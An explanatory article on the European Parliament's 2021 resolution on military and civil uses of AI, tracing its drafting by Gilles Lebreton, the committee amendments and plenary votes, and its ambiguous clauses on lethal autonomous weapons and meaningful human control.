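# The European Parliament's 2021 resolution on military and non-military uses of AI

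## What the resolution is and where it came from

On 20 January 2021 the European Parliament, the directly elected assembly of the European Union (EU), adopted a resolution on artificial intelligence (AI), international law and the authority of the state. Its members wanted humans to keep control over any decision to kill with the help of AI, and over the decisions that judges, doctors and officials make about people. The resolution's long title begins "Artificial intelligence: questions of interpretation and application of international law" and limits the subject to matters that affect the EU, in civil and military uses of AI and in "state authority outside the scope of criminal justice". The resolution is number P9_TA(2021)0009 in the Parliament's list of adopted texts. Gilles Lebreton, a French member, drafted it for the committee on legal affairs. It passed by 364 votes to 274, with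 52 abstentions, according to the summary in the Parliament's *Artificial intelligence*.

The resolution came from an own-initiative report, without a proposal from the Commission, the EU's executive. Most EU law begins with such a proposal, which Parliament and the governments of the member states then amend and adopt. The European Parliament's procedure file, also titled *Artificial intelligence*, lists Rule 54 of Parliament's Rules of Procedure as the basis for the report. One committee takes charge of an own-initiative report, and its rapporteur drafts the text and steers it to the vote. Other committees submit suggestions, known as opinions, and the full Parliament votes on the outcome.

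The resolution is not legally binding, unlike EU regulations, directives and decisions. No court can enforce it, no ministry has to cancel a contract because of it, and the Commission does not have to act on its requests. Its uses are political. Members can carry the position into later negotiations on legislation, where Parliament does have a say, and they can expect a written answer from the Commission, which came on 9 July 2021, almost six months after the vote. The EU treaties also give Parliament a stronger tool. A majority of all its members can formally ask the Commission for a legislative proposal, and the Commission must give reasons if it declines. Parliament did this in October 2020 for reports on the ethics of AI and on civil liability, but not for this one.

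Parliament has even less power over weapons. National security remains the responsibility of each member state, and the governments decide the EU's common foreign and security policy among themselves, usually unanimously. Parliament may ask questions and make recommendations, but it cannot legislate on what an army buys or how it fights. A government can therefore disagree with it without legal consequences. When a deputy urged France to work for a ban on "killer robots", the French government replied, in an answer on the Assemblée nationale's website, that opening treaty negotiations immediately would be the wrong response. It argued that there was no international definition of such weapons and that a ban would not work in practice.

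### Autonomous weapons and the law of war

Military AI includes autonomous weapons, but armies also use AI to process information, organise supplies and advise commanders. *Artificial Intelligence and Armed Conflicts* points out that journalists often treat military AI and autonomous weapons as the same thing. The narrower term, lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), has no settled meaning. Parliament defined them in 2018, and again in 2021, as weapons without meaningful human control over the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking individual targets. This definition covers a machine that searches an area, picks out a vehicle and strikes it with nobody in a position to judge the choice, but not a drone whose pilot chooses the target and fires from a distant base, however advanced the aircraft.

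The International Committee of the Red Cross uses the same two functions in its definition, but requires only that the weapon can perform them without human intervention. By that definition, some air-defence systems that navies have used for decades are already autonomous weapons. Parliament's definition depends on the quality of human control, so the same hardware could be a LAWS under one army's procedures but not under another's. This difference partly explains why people disagreed about whether such weapons existed. A July 2020 report by the Assemblée nationale concluded that they did not, because although automated lethal weapons had long existed, so-called autonomous systems were rarely fully autonomous.

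"Meaningful human control" had no agreed legal definition in 2021 either. Roughly, it means that a person understands the situation, makes the decision and can stop the system. An operator who approves one target after another on a screen, with a few seconds for each, is formally in charge but arguably controls very little. The hard part is deciding how much time, information and power to intervene the operator needs, which is why governments and campaigners can endorse the phrase while meaning quite different things by it.

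The legal case for human control comes from the rules on attacks in international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. Distinction requires fighters to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm that commanders must expect would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Precaution requires them to verify targets, choose means that spare civilians, and call off an attack if the target proves to be wrong. A sensor may be able to tell a tank from a bus, but weighing the value of a bridge against the lives of the people crossing it takes judgement, and lawyers dispute whether anyone has made that judgement if a machine picks the target hours after a person switched it on. The European Parliament's *Rapport sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2021), the committee report behind the resolution, describes proportionality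 more loosely than the treaties do, as a balance between the aim and the means, but it insists that a human being must always make the assessment.

No treaty dealt specifically with autonomous weapons. Where treaties contain no rule, the Martens clause keeps people under the protection of the principles of humanity and the dictates of the public conscience. The clause is named after Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate to the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. Lawyers disagree about how much it forbids by itself. Some read it as a reminder that older customary law still applies, others as an independent standard that new weapons must meet. Parliament's committee on foreign affairs leaned towards the second reading. A passage of its draft opinion, reproduced on the tracking website Parltrack, describes the clause as "the ultimate test for the admissibility of an AI-enabled system in warfare".

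States were discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. In December 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts to "explore and agree on possible recommendations" on the subject. In *Keeping Control*, an early survey of European positions, the Dutch peace organisation PAX counted 19 states in favour of a ban, out of more than 70 that had expressed a view. By 2019 the group's agenda, reproduced in PAX's *Convergence* (2019), ranged from the human element in the use of lethal force to possible policy options, "without prejudging policy outcomes". That year the states parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, which are not a treaty. They include the principles that humanitarian law applies in full and that humans remain responsible for decisions on the use of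 weapons.

Decisions under the CCW need consensus, so a single state can block one. The European Leadership Network's *Challenges of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* argued that a legally binding text was unlikely to win consensus, so states should begin with a political commitment to human control, using a Franco-German proposal as a possible starting point. In 2020 the talks had still produced neither a treaty nor an agreed definition.

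### Parliament's earlier calls for a ban

Parliament had already adopted a resolution on armed drones on 27 February 2014, by 534 votes to 49. It called for a ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons "which enable strikes to be carried out without human intervention". Parliament's main concern at the time, however, was the use of drones for unlawful targeted killings. As *European Parliament's New Guidelines on Military and Non-Military use of AI* recounts, members wanted to make sure that EU states neither carried out such killings nor helped other states to do so.

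On 5 July 2018 members voted 390 to 103, with 110 abstentions, to call for urgent negotiations on an international ban on weapons that lack human control over the use of force, according to *Parliamentary actions in Europe*, a round-up by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty. The Greens/EFA group had been pressing the other political groups for months to hold a debate and pass a resolution on killer robots alone.

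Parliament adopted an earlier resolution, on autonomous weapons, on 12 September 2018. Six political groups, from the centre-right to the left, tabled the text together, and it passed by 566 votes to 47, with 73 abstentions, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Resolution on autonomous weapon systems*. Members wanted the EU to adopt a common position before the CCW states met that November, one that would secure meaningful human control over the critical functions of weapons. They also wanted the EU to work towards negotiations on "a legally binding instrument prohibiting lethal autonomous weapons systems", as quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *Heed the European Parliament's Call*. One of their reasons was that bad code, or a cyber-attack by a hostile state or an armed group, could make such a weapon malfunction. They also pointed to an open letter of August 2017, in which 116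 founders of robotics and AI companies had asked governments to prevent an arms race.

Members described lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) as ranging from missiles capable of selective targeting to learning machines that decide whom, when and where to fight. In the same resolution, they stated that EU forces operated no LAWS. These statements may conflict, because European arsenals already held missiles that choose among targets after launch. Both can be true only if whether a missile counts as LAWS depends on how much control the people firing it keep, and members did not say how much control would put a missile outside the definition.

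Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief, was receptive. She told Parliament that autonomous weapons must remain under human control and intended to raise the matter with the defence ministers, according to *Autonomous weapons must remain under human control, Mogherini says at European Parliament*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. But the governments still had no common position in January 2021, despite Parliament's earlier overwhelming vote, and Parliament again asked them to adopt one urgently.

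### Lebreton's report

Parliament announced the new file on 16 January 2020, and Lebreton became rapporteur on 27 January. On 19 February, the Commission published its White Paper on AI, which opened a consultation on future legislation. The White Paper proposed stricter rules for riskier applications but left out military uses, an omission the legal affairs committee noted in recital K of its report. The omission cannot have been the reason for the file, which already existed, but it gave Lebreton a good argument for spending most of his effort on weapons. The omission was unsurprising, since the Commission was preparing rules for the EU's internal market and defence is the responsibility of the member states.

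Lebreton, a professor of public law, sat with Identity and Democracy, a group of nationalist parties. He set out his approach in a working document of 29 April 2020. *Idea of a European artificial intelligence agency is controversial in European Parliament*, a report by the Brussels news service Agence Europe, gives the fullest account of it. Lebreton thought the Commission's work left out the military side of AI. He recalled that Parliament had voted in 2018 for a treaty banning LAWS, but told his colleagues that the positions of the major military powers made such a treaty unlikely. To influence the UN experts, he said, Parliament would do better to offer "constructive proposals to regulate the use of these systems".

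This was a real change of direction, and there are arguments for and against it. The CCW works by consensus, so demanding a ban that the strongest armies reject may well achieve nothing there, whereas rules on use might at least be considered. But states that want a ban do not have to wait for the CCW. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines was agreed outside it, without the United States, Russia or China, and the deputy who questioned the French government cited France's part in that campaign as the example to follow. Setting conditions for using a weapon also means accepting that some uses of it are lawful, which is awkward for an assembly on record as wanting the weapon banned. Lebreton's colleagues never made him choose between the two approaches, and the final text contains both.

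The committee was due to discuss the working document on 12 May 2020, alongside draft reports on ethics, civil liability and intellectual property, but postponed the item. Parliament was by then preparing about a dozen reports on AI, and dividing them among the committees had been difficult. The report on criminal law had gone to the civil liberties committee, which is presumably why the title of Lebreton's report includes the words "outside the scope of criminal justice".

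Lebreton described his aim most plainly after the final vote, in the European Parliament's press release *Guidelines for military and non-military use of Artificial Intelligence*. He said AI must remain "a tool used only to assist decision-making" or to help people act, and must never replace them or relieve them of responsibility. He meant this for the army, the courts and the health service, which he called "three areas of state sovereignty" in a statement quoted in *European Parliament’s Report on Artificial Intelligence*. He hoped it would prepare the ground for the Commission's coming proposal for a law on AI. The principle is easier to apply in court, where a judge can set aside a program's suggestion and write her own judgment, than on a ship under missile attack, where the crew may have only seconds to act and it is hard to distinguish assisting a decision from making it.

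The working document dealt mainly with LAWS and the UN talks, and it gave no example of AI challenging state authority in civil life. The wider scope came from the committee's debate of 16 June 2020. In the explanatory statement attached to the committee's report, Lebreton wrote that several members had wanted the report to cover state authority outside military matters too, and that he had chosen health and justice because they were particularly sensitive. Others had asked for private international law, the rules that determine which country's courts hear a cross-border dispute and which country's law applies, such as one over an accident with a self-driving car abroad. He added this only briefly, since Parliament limits the length of such reports.

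## How the committees and the full Parliament settled the text

Lebreton's draft resolution, dated 14 July 2020, had 27 paragraphs, and the version that reached the full Parliament had more than 70. Parltrack lists 387 amendments, but only 135 of them were to Lebreton's text, in the legal affairs committee (JURI). The rest were to draft opinions that four other committees wrote for JURI, each under its own rapporteur: 67 in the foreign affairs committee (AFET), 82 in the civil liberties committee (LIBE), and 103 in the transport and internal market committees together. A large majority for one of these opinions therefore does not show support for Lebreton's report.

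### The defence side

Members concerned with defence worked through the foreign affairs committee (AFET), which the European Parliament's procedure file lists as an associated committee. Under Rule 57, an associated committee has more say over the final text than a committee that gives an ordinary opinion. Urmas Paet, an Estonian liberal, drafted AFET's opinion. The file does not list Parliament's security and defence body (SEDE), which was still a subcommittee of AFET in 2020. SEDE's chair, Nathalie Loiseau, submitted her proposals to AFET, as Parltrack's *5 Amendments of Nathalie LOISEAU related to 2020/2013(INI)* shows.

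AFET adopted its opinion on 6 July by 60 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions, eight days before the date on Lebreton's draft. One dispute in the committee concerned the Martens clause, which Paet had wanted to make the ultimate test for any military AI system. Loiseau proposed that the clause should only "guide" the decision. Juozas Olekas, the Lithuanian who followed the opinion for the Socialists and Democrats (S&D), wanted a minimum standard that lawyers could apply more easily, based on whether an army can use the system in compliance with humanitarian law. Under Paet's wording, a weapon that met every rule on targeting could still fail because the public conscience rejected it, while Olekas made compliance the minimum requirement and left open what other objections might be raised.

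Four amendments went to split roll calls, in which members vote by name on separate parts of a text, and each survived only in part. Amendment 13 invited Russia and the United States, as the main developers of LAWS, to halt all design, prototyping and production. AFET kept the halt but addressed it to every developer, which made it easier to ask of an ally and harder for a rival to dismiss. Amendment 34 proposed holding to account any civilian or military authorities whose AI systems overstepped legal limits, "including before the International Criminal Court". AFET removed the reference to the court, which fitted badly anyway because the court tries individuals, not authorities. JURI later cited the court's founding treaty, but only for its prohibition of genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes.

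Markéta Gregorová, a Czech member of the Greens/EFA group, wrote the other two, according to Parltrack's *5 Amendments of Markéta GREGOROVÁ related to 2020/2013(INI)*. In amendment 51 she wanted member states to announce in advance the economic, diplomatic and military consequences for anyone who hacked a highly autonomous European weapon, and to make them severe enough to deter an attack. AFET kept only her reminder of Parliament's 2018 warning about malfunctions. In amendment 65 she asked the members of the UN Security Council to classify armed, fully autonomous drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction. She cited the harm they could do and their inability to distinguish fully between military and civilian targets. That would have been a large step, because the term usually means nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the harm from a swarm depends a good deal on its size and payload.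 AFET kept a general call for non-proliferation.

JURI adopted much of this work. Two of Olekas's proposals, listed in Parltrack's *Activities of Juozas OLEKAS related to 2020/2013(INI)*, became paragraphs 19 and 20 of JURI's report almost unchanged. One welcomes a UN expert group on how states should behave in cyberspace, and the other asks the EU's foreign policy chief to prepare global negotiations on arms control for AI. But JURI dropped the proposed halt on development, so members called for a treaty without asking anyone to stop work in the meantime. It also dropped AFET's proposal for a European AI agency, which would have set common standards, certified and monitored systems, and cooperated with NATO on military AI. Marcos Ros Sempere, who followed Lebreton's report for the S&D, had proposed the agency again in JURI and reminded colleagues that Parliament had raised the idea in 2017.

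### Rewriting Lebreton's draft

Ros Sempere wrote more than two-fifths of the JURI amendments, and Parltrack collects his in *57 Amendments of Marcos ROS SEMPERE related to 2020/2013(INI)*. They also show Lebreton's original draft, which described LAWS as weapons that can identify a target and decide to attack it without human intervention. The draft treated them as lawful if a human could take over command at any time, and banned only systems without any human control. Under the draft, armies would use them in clearly defined cases, following authorisation procedures that the public, or at least the national parliament, could read. Lebreton also noted that the European Defence Fund (EDF) pays for innovative military research, including research on LAWS.

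This was the regulatory approach he had announced in April, and many members did not accept it. In four of the five committees (all except transport), members tabled texts that restated Parliament's earlier calls for a ban. Ros Sempere asked JURI to delete the clauses on authorisation procedures and on the EDF, and to add a demand for an EU-wide strategy against LAWS and a ban on "killer robots". The final text included this demand and the definition he proposed, which Parliament had used in 2018, of LAWS as weapons without meaningful human control.

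However, the committee kept Lebreton's condition for lawfulness. Ros Sempere had tried to replace "lawful" with a stricter formula about authorisation, but the report still called LAWS lawful under strict human control. This had made sense with Lebreton's definition, since an army can supervise a weapon that is technically able to act alone, but it is hard to see what the sentence could apply to with Ros Sempere's definition.

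In other places the two sides' wording combined well. Lebreton had required human control over all military uses of AI. Ros Sempere extended this to civil uses, and Adrián Vázquez Lázara, the Spanish liberal who chaired JURI, inserted the word "meaningful" (Parltrack, *15 Amendments of Adrián VÁZQUEZ LÁZARA related to 2020/2013(INI)*). Both changes are in paragraph 3 of the report. Vázquez Lázara also added that a human must always make the final decision in court. He proposed welcoming the exclusion of weapons without meaningful human control from EDF funding. Gregorová had pointed out in AFET that Parliament and the governments had already agreed on such an exclusion. Vázquez Lázara and Ros Sempere also corrected the English draft, which had left out the "not" in Lebreton's call for member states to make sure that powerful private groups with advanced AI did not challenge the authority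 of the state.

The text was assembled from many pieces, and some do not fit together. In paragraph 7 of JURI's report, the European Parliament's *L'intelligence artificielle* (2021), members call on researchers to build "this principle" into military AI, but the preceding paragraph contains no principle. The sentence came from Paet's draft, where it followed the Martens clause. Members also declare in paragraph 7 that no authority may certify such a system, but in paragraph 14 they ask for rigorous certification schemes. Olekas had seen the problem in AFET and limited the prohibition to systems that breach the principles. JURI's version omits his correction and, read literally, forbids certifying any military AI.

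### A total ban, or no restraint on armies

Some members wanted to go much further than either Lebreton or Ros Sempere. In LIBE, amendment 36 called for a ban on developing, using and spreading autonomous weapons "regardless of the degree of automation". According to amendment 42, AI systems are complex and can behave in ways that nobody designed, so "meaningful human oversight" is difficult to define and, in war, difficult to monitor. The amendment added that states would negotiate for years over definitions while armies deployed the weapons, and that precaution therefore required an immediate ban on all autonomous weapons, "not just fully autonomous weapons". Amendment 45 also called for an end to all research into automating weapons further.

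These demands closely resemble those of Mick Wallace, an Irish member of the Left group, in Parltrack's *6 Amendments of Mick WALLACE related to 2020/2013(INI)*. He had asked AFET for a total ban, either within the CCW or through a new treaty, and for an end to the same research. He and Özlem Demirel, a German member of his group, had even proposed banning all use of AI in military affairs. Their amendment also appears in Parltrack's *Activities of Özlem DEMIREL related to 2020/2013(INI)*. Clare Daly followed the LIBE opinion for the same group.

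I think amendment 42 is right about the difficulty and less convincing about the remedy.

Negotiators seeking to ban all autonomous weapons would still have to agree on what counts as autonomous. Another LIBE amendment cited the treaties against chemical and biological weapons as precedents for banning a whole category. But inspectors can look for the substances and organisms those treaties prohibit, whereas the same drone may be autonomous or not depending on its software.

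JURI amendment 80 was at the other end of the range. It described military AI as a priority for the armed forces of the main global powers, and proposed that no European legislation should reduce the "ability, power, effectiveness or efficiency" of the armies of member states or any other NATO country. Defence belongs to the member states, so a demand that the EU leave their armies alone was not unusual. But taken literally, the amendment would have ruled out almost any requirement of human control, because waiting for a person's decision usually takes time.

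Both camps worried about an arms race. Gregorová argued most bluntly in AFET that the major powers develop these weapons in secret and have an interest in the fastest and most effective ones, regardless of the law. Supporters of a total ban therefore wanted to act before the weapons spread, while defenders of military freedom wanted to avoid falling behind. JURI's report calls for meaningful human control over all military AI, but also for the EU and its members to monitor the military AI of authoritarian states.

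LIBE adopted its opinion, drafted by the Polish conservative Patryk Jaki, on 17 November by 56 votes to 4. JURI adopted the full report on 10 December by 16 votes to 4. The record of the JURI vote lists five S&D members as present but none as voting, and gives no reason. If they are counted, 16 of about 25 members present supported the report, a much smaller majority than 16 to 4.

### The votes in the full Parliament

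Members voted on the disputed passages first. The presiding vice-president announced those results on 19 January, according to the European Parliament's *Announcement of voting results* (2021), and members voted on the whole text on 20 January. The figures below come from Parliament's *Results of votes* (2021).

| Passage | For | Against | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| § 22, transparency and human intervention | 668 | 2 | 23 |
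| § 22, independent audits, including of military AI | 386 | 253 | 54 |
| § 28, discussing autonomous weapons in the CCW | 396 | 257 | 39 |
| § 28, EU help in harmonising national approaches | 571 | 71 | 51 |
| § 33, whole paragraph | 396 | 274 | 23 |
| § 34, without the words on last resort and lawfulness | 664 | 8 | 19 |
| § 34, LAWS as a last resort, lawful only under strict control | 360 | 314 | 19 |
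| § 37, whole paragraph | 362 | 301 | 30 |
| § 50, whole paragraph | 417 | 215 | 61 |
| § 56, without the prior assessment | 556 | 103 | 34 |
| § 56, assessment before any facial recognition moratorium | 345 | 323 | 25 |
| § 72, amendment 1 | 223 | 454 | 16 |
| Resolution as a whole | 364 | 274 | 52 |

The plenary kept every disputed passage and rejected the only amendment, amendment 1, so JURI's wording did not change. The voting list attributes the amendment and all the requests for separate and split votes only to "MEPs", although it names the political groups behind such requests for several other reports in the same session.

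The closest votes were about how far to qualify a demand. Without the disputed words in paragraph 34, members would still have insisted on human supervision of lethal decisions, but would no longer have said that LAWS could be lawful. A switch of about two dozen votes would have removed those words. JURI had presented them as a restriction, explaining in a statement of 10 December, quoted by the defence news publisher Janes, that "it must be humans that decide between life and death". An opponent of LAWS could just as reasonably read them as permission. Some of the 314 who voted against the words may instead have thought that "last resort" restricted armies too much, and the vote totals do not distinguish between the two objections.

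Paragraph 28's statements on the CCW, the stalled international debate and the EU's role closely follow three amendments in the transport committee. In the full Parliament, members readily agreed that the EU should help governments to harmonise their positions, but 257 voted against the part that named the CCW as the place to discuss autonomous weapons. Some may have done so because they wanted a treaty negotiated outside the CCW, which works by consensus, though the vote counts don't show their reasons.

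### Why the majority was narrow

The resolution passed with 364 votes in favour, about 53% of the votes cast, or 57% without abstentions, which Parliament excludes when determining a simple majority. Janes called the adoption "overwhelming", but the margin was too narrow for that description. In the same session, members adopted a report on the European Arrest Warrant by 444 to 139, and another JURI report, on the monitoring of EU law, by 504 to 123.

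The committee results differed from the plenary result partly because the votes were on different texts. The majorities of 60 to 6 and 56 to 4 were for opinions that Paet and Jaki had drafted, and JURI later discarded some of AFET's demands. Of the committee votes, only JURI's was on Lebreton's report, and the S&D members of JURI did not vote.

Lebreton's membership of Identity and Democracy (ID) may explain the rest, since some members may well have refused to endorse a report with an ID rapporteur, whatever it said. Other groups rarely supported ID's texts. In that session, Parliament rejected ID's alternative resolution on cultural heritage by 586 votes to 90 and adopted only one of its 18 amendments to the report on monitoring EU law.

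Most members outside Lebreton's ID group who voted for or against the resolution supported it. The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2021) for 19 January lists 73 ID members in the day's first vote. Even if all 73 voted for the resolution the next day, members outside the group still backed it by 291 to 274. The 274 votes against must have come from more than one group, since no group had as many as 200 members.

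The votes on single paragraphs suggest that opponents objected to the resolution's content. The resolution itself had 274 opponents, but more members opposed the wording on lawful LAWS (314), paragraph 37 (301) and the condition on facial recognition (323). A member who had lost several of those votes had grounds for rejecting the whole text, whoever its author was. Most opponents still supported the central demand, since well over 200 of the 274 must have voted for the part of paragraph 34 that requires human supervision of lethal decisions.

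## What it says about military AI and autonomous weapons

Just over half of the resolution, paragraphs 3 to 50, covers public international law and military uses of AI. Paragraphs 1 and 2 contain definitions and general principles. The paragraph numbers are the same in JURI's report and the adopted text, including its Polish version, the European Parliament's *Sztuczna inteligencja* (2021). Members welcomed some military uses of AI, such as training exercises, monitoring soldiers' health, and robots that clear mines or enter contaminated areas.

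### Rules for all military AI

Members asked the Commission to adopt definitions of an AI system and an autonomous system. In the English text on Parltrack, an AI system "displays behaviour simulating intelligence", for instance by collecting data, interpreting its surroundings and acting "with some degree of autonomy" towards a specific goal. An autonomous system uses predetermined instructions "without being limited to such instructions", although its goal and its developer's choices constrain it.

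This definition of autonomy doesn't consider human control. A program can be autonomous in this sense even if an officer checks its every step, and a munition that dives at any radar signal of a preset type may not be, even if nobody can call it back, because it only follows its instructions. The definition also sets a low threshold, which a good route planner might meet. British doctrine has set higher ones that hardly any weapon would meet. The 2011 version, which PAX quotes, reserved the word "autonomous" for systems with a human level of situational understanding, and the 2017 version reserved it for systems that understand "higher-level intent and direction".

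Paragraph 3 sets the general test of control. AI must remain under meaningful human control, so that a person always has "the means to correct, halt or disable it", in the words of the European Parliament's summary. Members had in mind unforeseen behaviour, accidents, cyber-attacks, and outsiders who interfere with the technology or acquire it. Control is also most likely to fail in these situations. For example, an enemy who jams a drone's radio link cuts off the person who is supposed to disable it. Engineers can make the drone abandon its attack whenever it loses contact, but members did not ask for this, and an army might well prefer that the drone continue, since otherwise any jammer would defeat it. The test also covers only the means of control, so an operator who has a stop button but never looks at the screen would pass.

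Under paragraphs 8 and 9, people keep ultimate responsibility for decisions, and it must be possible to identify the person who took each one. States, parties to a conflict and individuals are all responsible for what AI systems do, including accidental effects. The resolution does not divide this responsibility between, say, a government, a commander and a software engineer. The rule is workable for governments because a state can be responsible for a breach that nobody intended. But war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so a commander whose drone hit a clinic because of a software fault would probably escape conviction. An amendment in LIBE called for an international regime for assigning legal responsibility, but the military clauses contain nothing so specific.

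In paragraph 12, Parliament recalled that a weapon's novelty does not excuse breaches of the law of war. It relied on the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion of 8 July 1996, which held that humanitarian law applies to nuclear weapons even though most of its principles predate them. By the same reasoning, humanitarian law applies to a new military system even if no rule mentions it, but this does not make the system unlawful. In the same opinion, the court could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival is at stake.

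The demands on people during an attack are stricter. Paragraph 25 requires that a human being always assess proportionality. One JURI amendment would have accepted an assessment "made, or expressly approved, by a human being", but the adopted text leaves out the approval option. A commander can presumably still use a program's estimate of civilian deaths, as long as the commander makes the proportionality assessment. In paragraph 26, members required the operator to understand the situation fully, notice when circumstances change, and be able to intervene in an attack or break it off. The system must be predictable, reliable and resilient. Members also wanted it to detect changes, but the operator must still watch for them. In paragraph 22, they warned against human decisions based solely on data, profiles and recommendations from machines.

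Paragraph 30 lists minimum requirements for military AI. It must distinguish combatants from non-combatants and recognise when a fighter is surrendering or already out of action. It must not have indiscriminate effects or cause unnecessary suffering, and it must respect proportionality and precaution. Members applied the list to all AI in a military context, but these requirements make little sense for non-combat software, such as a program that orders spare parts.

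JURI also weakened the list it took from AFET. In its opinion, which the European Parliament printed with JURI's report, AFET ruled out training on biased data. JURI ruled out only training on deliberately incomplete data, although most gaps in data are accidental. This change may matter little in practice, because the system itself must still be unbiased. JURI's omission of AFET's rule against targeting a category of people matters more, because that rule could have stopped an army from setting a weapon to attack every adult man in an area.

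The adopted text also kept the faults in paragraph 7, where members ask researchers to build an unidentified "principle" into military AI and forbid its certification. The sentence followed the Martens clause in Paet's draft, but in the JURI amendments it followed a call to keep military AI within the strict limits of international law. JURI's final version puts both the clause and the call in paragraph 15, too far from paragraph 7 for a reader to connect them with the "principle".

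### The clauses on lethal autonomous weapons

In paragraph 27, Parliament repeated the 2018 definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) as weapons without meaningful human control over their critical functions. It added that human operators must always make the decision to select a target and take lethal action, exercising meaningful control, oversight and the necessary judgement. The Committee on Foreign Affairs (AFET) had written this rule for weapons with a high level of autonomy. The Committee on Legal Affairs (JURI) extended it to weapons with a certain level of autonomy, so it covers many weapons besides LAWS. Parliament also called for an EU-wide strategy against LAWS and a ban on "killer robots" (paragraph 29), and demanded that AI should not be able to make autonomous decisions involving distinction, proportionality or precaution (paragraph 31).

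According to paragraph 34, armies should use lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) only as a last resort, and LAWS are lawful only under strict human control, which must allow a person to take over command at any time. Members wanted a ban without exception on "human off the loop" systems, which are wholly outside human control and oversight.

Members kept Lebreton's rule that LAWS may be used only in specific cases and under accessible authorisation procedures (paragraph 37). Under the resolution, LAWS must also comply with the CCW, including its prohibition of excessively injurious effects (38). Members suggested adding LAWS to the list of weapons in the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 (39). That treaty obliges governments to assess exports in eight categories, from battle tanks to small arms, and to refuse them if, for example, they know that the buyer would use the weapons for genocide or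 war crimes. It does not ban the weapons themselves. The resolution adds that LAWS should not look human, so that people cannot mistake a robot for a person (40).

### A ban or a conditional permission

If lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) lack meaningful human control by definition, no LAWS can be under strict human control, so paragraph 34 cannot make any of them lawful. Yet members went on to regulate their use and trade.

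The conflict arose because JURI replaced Lebreton's definition, which covered any weapon able to attack without human intervention, but kept his conditions in paragraphs 34 and 37. Paragraphs 38 to 40 probably come from Lebreton's draft too, since they also treat LAWS as weapons that an army may own. The rule in paragraph 27 that human operators must decide on lethal action came from AFET's opinion, which did not define LAWS or state that they could be lawful. The resolution therefore uses "LAWS" both for weapons that can act alone and for weapons that nobody meaningfully controls.

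Both meanings appear even within paragraph 27, where members oppose "LAWS capable of attack without meaningful human control". Their definition of LAWS already covers the rest of that phrase.

Readers who see a ban can point out that this is the resolution's only definition of LAWS. Members also recalled, in paragraphs 27 and 32, Parliament's demand to stop the development, production and use of LAWS. On this view, paragraph 34 means that a weapon an army puts under strict human control is no longer a LAWS and may be lawful. The rules on authorisation and trade are then a fallback until a treaty exists, and for states that refuse to join one. This reading fits paragraph 37, which covers states inside and outside NATO, and paragraph 39, whose stated aim is to prevent uncontrolled spread. It does not explain "last resort", because someone who wants a weapon banned has no reason to say when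 an army may use it.

The other reading is that members permitted LAWS under conditions. Lawyers usually prefer an interpretation that gives every clause an effect. If members had wanted to ban all LAWS, they would not have needed to add at the end of paragraph 34 that systems wholly outside human control must be banned. They would also have had little reason to encourage states, in paragraph 36, to assess what autonomous equipment had contributed to their security. The "killer robots" of paragraph 29 would then be the systems wholly outside human control, and an army could use other LAWS if it met the conditions. But this reading leaves the definition in paragraph 27 with no effect. It is also hard to reconcile with the rule that operators must make the decision to attack, since being able to take over command is not the same as making that decision.

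I think more of the clauses fit the reading that the resolution permits lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) than the reading that it bans them. Parliament's January 2021 press release nevertheless presented the text as a ban, describing the strategy "against" LAWS as a strategy "to prohibit them". Janes reported after the committee vote that the text rejected "human-out-of-the-loop" weapons, and after the final vote that it called for the prohibition of LAWS, although the wording had not changed in between.

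### One munition in three modes

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area, looks for a target and dives into it. A hypothetical model, which members did not discuss, could have three settings. In approval mode, the software proposes a vehicle and waits for an operator to approve the attack. In supervised mode, the software selects and attacks a vehicle while an operator watches and can abort. In locked mode, nobody can intervene after launch.

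| Mode | § 3: can a person stop it at any time? | § 27: does a person decide on the target? | § 34: is its use lawful? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval | Yes, while the link holds | Yes, if the operator really judges the target | Yes, under strict control |
| Supervised | Yes, while the link holds | Unclear: the operator can only object | Apparently, as a last resort |
| Locked | No | No | No, members wanted a ban |

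Approval mode is the easiest to defend because it is close to remote operation, although the software finds the vehicle. The European Student Think Tank's *Towards Comprehensive Regulation* (2025) notes that Parliament's 2018 resolution treated automated, remotely operated and teleoperated systems as non-autonomous. But an operator who accepts every proposal within seconds, and sees only what the software displays, runs the risk that members described in paragraph 22 and lacks the understanding they required in paragraph 26.

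Locked mode fails because paragraph 3 requires that someone be able to stop the system at all times. The officer who launched the munition could argue that it was never wholly outside human control, having chosen the area, the time and the type of target, but this does not satisfy the requirement. The same rule would also prohibit many ordinary fire-and-forget missiles if their guidance counts as AI, although members gave no sign of wanting to scrap those.

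The resolution's clauses lead to different conclusions about the munition in supervised mode. The operator can halt it, as paragraph 3 requires, and take over command at any time, as paragraph 34 requires. But the software selected the vehicle and began the attack, and if the operator does nothing, people may die without anyone having decided on that target. One government lawyer could approve the munition under paragraph 34 while another rejected it under paragraph 27.

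The number of munitions also matters. An operator who supervises one munition over open water, with a minute to examine each target, may well understand the situation. If the same operator has to supervise twenty with the same stop button, and each finds a target every five minutes on average, there are four attacks a minute. That leaves fifteen seconds to examine each target, and less when several attacks coincide.

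Paragraph 31 raises a further problem because it requires that AI not be able to make certain decisions alone. This munition can make them alone in locked mode, and it has that ability even when the army uses another setting. Under a strict reading, the manufacturer would have to remove the locked mode, and perhaps the supervised mode, before an army could use the munition at all.

Friends of Europe's *In banning autonomous weapons, Europe must take the lead* argues that nobody can tell a weapon's level of autonomy from the outside, so rules should govern the relationship between people and machines. This approach supports the definition in paragraph 27 but makes the listing in paragraph 39 hard to apply. An export official can find out whether a munition can attack alone, at least if the manufacturer opens the software for inspection, but not how many munitions each of the buyer's operators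 will have to watch. Export control therefore needs a definition like Lebreton's.

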